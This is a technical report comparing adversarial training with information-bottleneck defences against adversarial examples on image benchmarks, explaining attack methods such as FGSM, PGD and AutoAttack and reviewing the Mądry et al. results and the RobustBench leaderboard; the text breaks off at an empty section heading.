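# Adversarial training and information-bottleneck defences compared on image benchmarks

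## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and the information bottleneck

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The change can be too small for a person to see. Researchers have proposed many defences, and this report compares two of them. Adversarial training trains the network on adversarial examples, generating new ones at each step against the current version of the network. The information bottleneck (IB) aims to make the network keep little information about the image beyond what the label requires, and it needs no attack during training.

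### The perturbation budget

An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck. Every experiment therefore fixes a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make. The size of a change depends on how it is measured, and most experiments use one of two measures.

The l-infinity norm of a perturbation is the biggest change it makes to any single value in the image. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Papers write this budget as 8/255, 8, or 0.031.

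The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. It lets the attacker change some values much more than others. With an l2 budget of 0.5 on a small colour image of 3,072 values, the attacker can shift one value by half its range, or all of them by a little over two levels each. Moving every value by the full 8 levels would give an l2 length of about 1.7, well over that budget. Neither set of permitted changes contains the other, so a network that resists attacks under one norm may fail under the other.

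Changes of 3% can matter because their effects add up across many inputs, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains. If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average size m, an attacker can move the sum by ε·m·n by raising each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative. For 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the sum moves by about 96m. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and with equal weights it would typically move the sum by less than 2m. The attack is effective because the small changes are coordinated, and a larger image gives the attacker more inputs to change.

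### The four image datasets

Nearly all the experiments use four public datasets of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of things such as cats and trucks. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 divides its 50,000 training images among 100 classes, according to TIB's catalogue entry *CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100* (2024), so a classifier sees a tenth as many examples of each class as on CIFAR-10. ImageNet is far larger, and experimenters normally use its 1,000-class version with images cropped or scaled to about 224 pixels a side.

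| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Values per image | Usual l-infinity budget | Usual l2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 | 784 | 0.3 | no common standard |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 100 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 3 |

The CIFAR budgets and the l-infinity budget for ImageNet are those used in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for comparing defences under one test. *RobustBench* adopted thresholds from earlier work, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same after any permitted change.

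MNIST's budget is much larger than the others, at nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 figure. People can still read the digits after changes of this size because, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. The near-binary pixels also make MNIST easier to defend, since rounding every pixel to black or white would undo most changes of 0.3, so success on MNIST is weak evidence about photographs.

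### Attacks, from one step to AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack within the budget. The attack is named because attacks vary greatly in strength. Nearly all the attacks below are "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights.

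The loss L(θ, x, y) grows as a network with weights θ gives less probability to the correct label y of image x. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker creates an adversarial example by keeping θ fixed and adjusting the pixels to raise it. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

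x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction for each value, +1 or −1, and the attacker moves every value by the whole budget in that direction, which takes only one gradient computation. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the fast gradient sign method was designed to be fast, not to find the best perturbation. The gradient at x describes the loss only close to x. If the loss curves within the perturbation budget, one long step can end at an image the model classifies correctly, even though another image within the budget would fool it.

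Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack, and its update rule is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

- xₜ is the altered image after t steps. The starting image x₀ is usually a random point within the budget around the original x.
- ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) is the gradient of the loss at the current altered image, so the direction can change from step to step.
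- α is the step size, normally well below ε.
- Π is the projection. If a step has gone over the budget, Π moves the image back to the nearest permitted one. For the l-infinity norm this means clipping each value separately.

If a pixel has a value of 100 and the budget is 8 levels, the permitted range runs from 92 to 108. With a step size of 2, a random start of 105 and a gradient that keeps pointing upwards, the value moves to 107, then to 109, which the projection clips to 108. Mądry and colleagues used this budget and step size on CIFAR-10, with 7 steps during training and up to 20 in testing.

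A PGD result therefore depends on several choices. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (Fischer and Alemi, 2020) lists the norm, the budget, the number of steps and the size of each step. Another choice is the number of restarts, which are fresh runs from different random starting points. An image adds to robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly after every run. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, one adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The network was the same in all three tests, but the attack increased from 1 gradient computation per image to 2,000.

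So many free choices leave room for a defender to pick, even innocently, an attack that happens to fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed most of that room with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. When too few recent steps have raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. It uses the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss in training, for 100 steps.
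- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, and tries to push the image into each of 9 chosen wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for 9 wrong classes, where the PGD attacks look for the most damaging perturbation of a permitted size.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, looks only at the network's output scores, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

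The second loss, the difference of logits ratio, avoids a problem with the cross-entropy loss. A network's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the cross-entropy loss turns these into probabilities. When the probability of the correct class is extremely close to 1, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant causes this without changing any of the network's predictions. The difference of logits ratio divides one gap between logits by another, so the constant cancels. In its basic form, it divides the gap between the logits of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

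The four attacks in AutoAttack can give very different robust accuracies for the same network. For one CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 89.48% under APGD-CE and 0.00% under targeted APGD-DLR. For another, at a budget of 0.031, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds, which lowered the second network's robust accuracy to 18.50%. Across 49 published networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them.

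### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. An attack tries only some of these perturbations, so finding one that causes a misclassification proves that the network is not robust on that image, but finding none does not prove that it is. Measured robust accuracy is therefore always at least as high as the true value.

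Computing exact robust accuracy is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Some methods compute a lower bound by proving that no permitted perturbation can change the label of a given image. This bound is occasionally close to the upper bound found by attacks. Croce and Hein cite an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3, which AutoAttack measured at 93.96%. Most networks have no useful lower bound, so the gap between their measured and true robust accuracy is unknown. The gap tends to be widest under gradient obfuscation, where a model's gradients mislead the attacks that rely on them. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence under test, can then lower the measured figure further than AutoAttack does.

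### Entropy and mutual information

The information bottleneck comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a label Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) · log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over the possible labels. Two equally likely labels give 1 bit, and the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 give log₂(10), about 3.3 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z. Mutual information is the difference:

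I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

It works the same in both directions, so I(Y;Z) = I(Z;Y), and it is zero when the two quantities are independent.

Suppose Y is a fair binary label, 0 or 1, and Z is a copy of Y sent through a noisy channel that flips it 10% of the time. Before seeing Z, one has 1 bit of uncertainty. After seeing it, one knows that Y has the same value with probability 0.9, which leaves

H(Y|Z) = −0.9 · log₂(0.9) − 0.1 · log₂(0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits.

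The mutual information is therefore about 0.531 bits. With no flips, I(Y;Z) would be 1 bit, so a 10% error rate removes nearly half the information. If flips occurred half of the time, I(Y;Z) would be 0.

### The information bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, asked how to compress a signal without losing the relevant information, which they defined as the information it carries about another variable. In their example, a transcript of speech carries far less information than the sound wave but loses nothing about the words. The transcript would be a bad summary if the task were to identify the speaker.

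In a classifier, X is the image, Y the label and Z the representation: the internal values that the network computes from the image and uses to predict the label. The IB objective, in the form that Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, give, is

minimise −I(Z;Y) + β · I(Z;X).

The term −I(Z;Y) lowers the loss as the representation Z carries more information about the label Y. The term β · I(Z;X) adds a penalty of β for each bit Z carries about the image X. At β = 0, compression does not reduce the loss, so Z can be a full copy of the image. As β grows, a detail must add more to the prediction to offset its penalty. Some papers, including the original one by Tishby and colleagues, attach β to the label term instead, so in those papers a large β means little compression.

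A toy task from Korshunova and colleagues makes the trade concrete. The label is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Feature x₁ lies between 0 and 10 when the label is +1 and between −10 and 0 when it is −1, so its sign always gives the label. Feature x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and its sign agrees with the label 90% of the time, exactly like the noisy channel above. Four possible representations then have these values:

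| Representation Z | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 1 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Sign of x₂ | 0.531 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Both signs | 1 | 1.469 | −0.27 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sign of x₁ scores best. Keeping the sign of x₂ as well adds 0.469 bits of information about the image but none about the label, which x₁ already determines. When β is above 1, the constant scores best and the classifier is useless. This threshold applies to any task, because Z is computed from X alone and so cannot contain more information about the label than about the image.

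Nobody can compute these quantities directly for real images. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) lists two exceptions, discrete variables and jointly Gaussian variables, but photographs fit neither case. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) still calls this difficulty the method's major drawback. Experimenters therefore train with substitutes, chiefly the variational information bottleneck (VIB), the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) and a kernel measure of dependence called HSIC.

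### Why compression might protect a classifier

An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 24,576 bits, and its label needs about 3.3. Most of the information in the image is therefore irrelevant to the label, and an adversarial perturbation seems to be irrelevant too, since it is a faint pattern that doesn't change what the image shows. A representation that discards irrelevant detail should discard the perturbation as well. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) uses the term "nuisance" for anything that affects the image but is independent of the label. It cites a theorem of Achille and Soatto that if a representation Z of the image X keeps all the information about the label, its information about a nuisance can be no greater than I(Z;X), so lowering I(Z;X) lowers this bound. Alemi and colleagues give a more mechanical reason, which is that their network maps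 each image to a distribution over representations instead of a single point, and the spread of that distribution can mask a small change to the image. If this works, it has an advantage over adversarial training, because the defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's norm or budget in advance.

The argument has a gap, however, because an attacker chooses the perturbation using the label and the network, so it is not a nuisance in Kudo's sense. Mutual information also ignores distance. In the toy task, a shift of 1 in x₁ flips its sign for only a tenth of the points. If x₁ is rescaled to run from −0.1 to 0.1, every number in the table stays the same, but a shift of 0.1 now flips the sign for every point. The IB objective favours x₁ equally in both cases. Adversarial training includes the perturbed images in the loss and so accounts for the perturbation budget directly. The IB losses, as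 Korshunova and colleagues observe, contain no explicit penalty for errors on perturbed images, so any protection has to be a by-product of compression.

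## Min-max training with projected gradient descent: the 2018 MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments

Before 2017, researchers trained networks on adversarial examples generated with one-step attacks such as FGSM, but slightly stronger attacks defeated these networks. In a paper posted in 2017 and presented at a conference in 2018, Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training the form that later work builds on. They stated the goal as an optimisation problem and used PGD to generate the training examples. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept about 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

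### The saddle-point objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can cause there:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- E is the average over images x and their labels y.
- S is the set of permitted perturbations δ.
- The inner maximisation keeps the weights fixed and searches for the worst δ. This is the attack.
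- The outer minimisation changes the weights to lower the loss that the attack achieves. This is the training.

Mathematicians call this a min-max or saddle-point problem, and the statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of the same form in the 1940s. It is appealing as a training goal because the inner maximum covers every perturbation in S. If ρ(θ) is close to zero, no attack within the budget can do much damage, including attacks not yet invented. A network that resists only FGSM has no such guarantee. The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum and covers only the norm and budget that define S.

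### A linear classifier worked by hand

For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact answer. Take two inputs, labels +1 and −1, and weights w = (2, −1). The classifier computes w·x and predicts its sign. The margin, y·(w·x), is positive when the prediction is correct. For x = (0.6, 0.2) with label +1,

margin = 2 · 0.6 − 1 · 0.2 = 1.0.

An attacker with budget ε can lower the first input by ε, which takes 2ε off the margin, and raise the second by ε, which takes off another ε. No other permitted change does more damage, so the worst margin is

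y·(w·x) − ε·(|w₁| + |w₂|) = 1.0 − 3ε.

The sum |w₁| + |w₂| is the l1 norm of w. At ε = 0.1 the attacked input is (0.5, 0.3) and the margin is 0.7, so the prediction is still correct. At ε = 0.4 the attacked input is (0.2, 0.6) and the margin is −0.2, so the prediction is wrong. The margin reaches zero at ε = 1/3.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier is ordinary training with ε times the l1 norm of the weights subtracted from every margin. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses a robust margin of this kind to analyse linear classifiers.

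The outer problem then adjusts the weights. Suppose the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), and training takes a single gradient step with a learning rate of 1. The step can use either the original input or the attacked one:

| Input used for the step | New weights | Clean margin | Worst margin at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No step | (2, −1) | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| Original, (0.6, 0.2) | (2.16, −0.95) | 1.11 | −0.14 |
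| Attacked, (0.2, 0.6) | (2.11, −0.67) | 1.13 | 0.02 |

Only the step at the attacked input makes the classifier robust on this example. It lowers the l1 norm of the weights from 3 to 2.78, mostly by shrinking the second weight, whereas the step at the original input raises the norm to 3.11.

A neural network has no such formula, and its loss can have many separate peaks within the budget. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) uses adversarial training as its first example of such problems and still calls the inner maximisation "inherently challenging". Mądry and colleagues used PGD to approximate this maximisation.

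### The training loop

Each training update works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Shift every pixel value by a random amount within the budget.
3. Run PGD on each image for a fixed number of steps.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images with their true labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
5. Take one gradient step on the weights, discard the altered images and move on to the next batch.

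The loop has to generate new examples each time because the worst perturbation changes with the weights. The original images serve only as starting points for the attack, and the network trains entirely on altered ones. Mądry and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε (l-infinity) | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| PGD steps | 40 | 7 |
| Step size | 0.01 | 2/255 |
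| Restarts within a batch | none | none |
| Network | two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, then a layer of 1,024 units | residual network with 5 residual units, in a simple version and one 10 times wider |

Madry et al. saw no benefit in restarting the attack during training, since each image gets a new random starting point the next time it comes up. On CIFAR-10 they also cropped and flipped the images at random, a common way to add variety to a training set. With seven attack steps, each CIFAR-10 update takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary one, and later researchers put much work into reducing this.

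The training attack is not especially thorough. On MNIST, its 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the permitted range is up to 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts at one end may be unable to reach the other.

### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Step 4 treats the adversarial example as a fixed training image. But the worst perturbation depends on the weights and may change when they do, so it isn't obvious that an update computed for the old perturbation will lower the new maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues justified the update with a theorem Danskin proved in 1967.

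Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one image with perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be the maximum of g over all permitted δ. Suppose that the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and varies continuously with θ and δ, and that the permitted set is closed and bounded, as the l-infinity set is. If a single perturbation δ* gives the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

One can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual. In the linear example, a small change in the weights doesn't flip their signs, so the worst perturbation stays the same and the gradient is exact.

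Real networks do not meet these conditions. Many contain ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, and max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest of several values. Both create kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks are harmless in practice because they take up a negligible part of the space and training almost never lands on one.

A bigger difficulty is that PGD finds local maxima. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the attack solves the inner problem only approximately. Mądry and colleagues addressed this by considering a smaller set of perturbations within which PGD's answer is the true maximum. The gradient step then lowers the worst loss within that set. This argument is reasonable, but it gives no guarantee against a worse perturbation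 that PGD missed elsewhere in the budget.

The theorem gives a weaker result when several perturbations tie for the worst, but Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one of them still lowers the robust loss φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample in which such a step raises φ, however small the learning rate.

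An example with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to the weights are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step of size t against the first gradient changes the weights by (−2t, −t). The first loss falls by 5t, but the second rises by 2t − t = t, so the maximum rises by t. A change of (0, −t) would have lowered both losses by t. The original proof established that φ rises when the weights move along the gradient, but its error was the inference that φ must fall when they move the opposite way.

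*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example, since making the model less sensitive to one can make it more sensitive to others. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that looks for a better direction using several adversarial examples for the same image. On CIFAR-10 it was more stable and raised robustness faster early in training, but PGD training performed better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values. Latorre and colleagues report that current theory cannot explain why. The case for the standard training step is therefore mainly empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

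### Does PGD find the worst perturbations?

If PGD usually missed the worst perturbations, the training loss could fall while the network stayed vulnerable. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images per dataset, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although they were much lower in the adversarially trained ones.

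The runs found more than one peak. Two final perturbations were about as far apart as two random points in the permitted set would be, and their directions were almost perpendicular. The loss dipped along a straight line between two peaks but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the loss surface seems to have many separate peaks of similar height, in which case it matters little which one PGD finds.

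This is good evidence that PGD gives consistent results, but weaker evidence that it finds the highest loss. All 100,000 runs used the same search method, so a narrow peak that PGD rarely reaches would not show up in the results. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. Five images per dataset is also a small sample, and their MNIST scores show that the starting point sometimes matters. With 100 steps, accuracy was 91.8% after one run and 89.3% after 20, so for about 2.5% of test images the extra runs found an adversarial example that a single run had missed.

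### The first-order adversary

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the image will find perturbations that raise the loss much more than PGD's do. They called such an attacker a first-order adversary, because a gradient consists of first derivatives. If the conjecture is right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to resist attackers with realistic computing power.

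The conjecture doesn't cover attackers who don't use gradients, which mattered for the MNIST network. The first version of the paper reported that this network, trained only against l-infinity attacks, was also quite accurate under PGD with an l2 budget of 4.5. That should have looked suspicious, since perturbations of this size can confuse even people. In a later version, Mądry and colleagues attacked the network with a method that uses only its decisions and found it "significantly more brittle". It was still more robust to l2 attacks than an ordinary network, but PGD had greatly overestimated its robustness.

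The likely cause is the network's first layer, where Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the 32 filters were used, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero for every pixel below some threshold. This is a real defence under an l-infinity budget, because a pixel far enough below the threshold stays below it after any permitted change. But the gradient there is also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The thresholds may also be tuned to the training budget, which would explain why accuracy on MNIST drops sharply once ε slightly exceeds 0.3. On CIFAR-10 the decline is smoother.

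Without adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues built models with the thresholds set by hand, along with the other regularities they had found in the trained network. PGD fooled these models on every test image.

### Scores by attack

The table gives the main results for the MNIST network and the wide CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
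| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on the logit gap | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD examples made on a second copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

"Logit gap" is a loss from Carlini and Wagner that compares the logit of the correct class with those of the wrong classes. The last row covers an attacker who cannot see the network's weights, and who instead trains another network in the same way, makes adversarial examples for it, and tries them on the target. On CIFAR-10 this attack is much weaker, leaving the network with 64.2% accuracy, compared with 50.0% when the attacker can see the weights and uses the same number of PGD steps.

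With ordinary training, the same MNIST network had an accuracy of 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM, and the wide CIFAR-10 network had 95.2% on clean images and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training therefore raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 42 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 8, a loss that many later papers tried to explain or reduce. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

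### Network size and one-step training

A robust classifier has to give the right label throughout a small box around each image, which may require a more complicated decision boundary than classifying the images alone. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected adversarial training to need larger networks. On MNIST they started with a network with 2 filters in the first convolutional layer and 4 in the second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same digit for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

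On CIFAR-10 they compared the simple and wide networks under three kinds of training. Mądry and colleagues report the following accuracies at ε = 8/255, along with the final loss on whichever images the network trained on:

| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
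| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

With PGD training, the wider network's training loss was about 50 times lower, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 2.1 points higher, compared with a 7.9-point gain in clean accuracy. The wide network came close to solving the min-max problem on the training images, at least against the attack used in training, yet it still misclassified more than half of the test images under PGD. This suggests that the main obstacle on CIFAR-10 was generalising to new images, and later improvements did depend heavily on additional training data. The MNIST experiment provides stronger evidence that size matters, but it mainly shows that a network can be too small.

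The FGSM rows show why the choice of attack in training matters. Both FGSM-trained networks scored 0.0% under PGD. They also did better on FGSM examples than on unaltered images, although an attack should lower accuracy. This second effect is usually called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation and produces a very restricted set of examples, so the network can learn to recognise the perturbations and use them to help infer the correct label.

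The FGSM-trained networks were also vulnerable to PGD examples made on another network. Mądry and colleagues made 7-step PGD examples on a wide network with ordinary training and tested the other networks on them. Accuracy fell to 56.5% for the wide FGSM-trained network but only to 86.0% for the wide PGD-trained one. One-step training works better with smaller perturbation budgets, where the loss is close to linear and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. Later researchers found ways to use one-step training at larger budgets.

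### Re-measurement by outside attackers

Mądry and colleagues held a public contest for each dataset, inviting other researchers to attack their networks. They released the code first, keeping the weights secret until later.

The CIFAR-10 contest used a separate wide network trained with the same method, so its scores differ slightly from those in the paper. According to *cifar10 challenge* (2017), the network's accuracy was 47.04% under a single run of 20-step PGD and 45.21% with 10 restarts. The best attack submitted by August 2018 reduced it to 44.71%. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released network and measured a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%, 3 points below the single-run PGD figure.

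| Attack in AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 network, ε = 8/255 | MNIST network, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| Targeted FAB | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| All four combined | 44.04% | 88.50% |

On CIFAR-10, the three attacks that use gradients give results within half a point of each other despite using different losses and search methods, which fits the first-order conjecture well. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does much worse. It would be expected to do better than the gradient-based attacks if the network's gradients were obfuscated, so they appear to be a reliable guide to the network's weaknesses.

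On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, which is consistent with the first-layer thresholds hiding some of the gradient. The effect on accuracy was small, however. *mnist challenge* (2017) lists 89.62% under 100-step PGD with 50 restarts, and the best attack submitted before the contest closed in 2022 lowered this to 88.00%.

The 3-point fall on CIFAR-10 made adversarial training credible because other defences fell much further in the same test. Croce and Hein re-tested several networks whose published scores were well above 47%. Feature scattering fell from a reported 60.6% to 36.64%, and adversarial interpolation training fell from 68.7% to 36.45%. Two networks trained with bilateral adversarial training, which had reported 58.6% and 66.9%, scored 29.35% and 26.93%. All four had seemed clearly better than the PGD-trained network but proved worse, even though they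 were also trained with variants of adversarial training. An April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard still lists 44.04% as the lowest robust accuracy measured for the 2018 network, and ranks that network 79th of 99 entries, above all three of these methods.

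## How robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 74%

The top CIFAR-10 entry in the April 2026 copy of RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, up from 44.04% for the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues. Clean accuracy also rose, from 87.14% to 93.68%. These results are the main reason to call adversarial training the state of the art. The top ten entries are all adversarially trained networks or systems built on one, and none of the 99 entries is an information-bottleneck method.

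### Who gets onto the leaderboard

Croce and colleagues accept a defence only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are not zero in general.
- It has no random components, so the same image always gives the same output.
- It does not solve an optimisation problem while classifying, for example by searching for a cleaner version of the image first.

Their reason is that defences outside these limits often block gradient-based attacks without becoming much more robust. Authors can enter their own models by running AutoAttack and posting the scores. Anyone can then submit a stronger adaptive attack, and the ranking uses each model's lowest robust accuracy found so far. One network's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% under an evaluation that included 30 restarts of Square Attack.

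The second condition, which bans randomness, excludes VIB networks that sample their representations at test time. A VIB network would qualify if it used the mean representation instead, and a network trained with an HSIC penalty needs no randomness. The rules therefore explain only part of the absence of bottleneck methods.

Entry is also voluntary, and the CIFAR-10 list has fallen behind. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models on it, all published between 2018 and 2024. The list is missing a network from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), which reported 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack, both higher than the listed leader. The network is an adversarially trained vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. A good bottleneck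 network could be missing too, so the absence of bottleneck methods from the list does not show that they would fail the test.

### Regularisers that scored almost zero

The list does include defences that resemble the bottleneck in one respect. They add a term to the training loss, called a regulariser, that is meant to give the network some desirable property, and they hope robustness will follow. Several of them did very badly:

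| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature regularisation | 83.11% | 38.50% |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 89.16% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Clustering training | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| None (ordinary training) | 94.78% | 0.00% |

Jacobian regularisation trains the network so that its gradients with respect to the pixels look like natural images. Adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients like this, but training a network to have them did not produce the same robustness.

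Curvature regularisation is the exception. It penalises sharp curvature in the loss near each image, which limits how much a small perturbation can increase the loss. Its 38.50% robust accuracy shows that a regulariser can provide real robustness if it constrains the loss on nearby images. The IB objective has no such term, so these results give some reason to doubt that it provides robustness, though they don't test it.

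Research on privacy provides a closer test. MID and BiDO reduce how strongly a network's internal values depend on the input, in order to stop the network from revealing its training images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, a 2026 paper, includes an AutoAttack test of face-recognition networks trained with these defences. At a budget of 0.031, a large residual network had 0% robust accuracy with either defence or with none. Under Square Attack alone, however, the MID network had 88.8% accuracy, compared with 0.2% for the undefended one. Testing with only this attack would have made the information penalty look like an excellent defence. Neither method was designed to resist adversarial examples, so the result is weak evidence about bottleneck classifiers that were.

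### The ingredients of the rise

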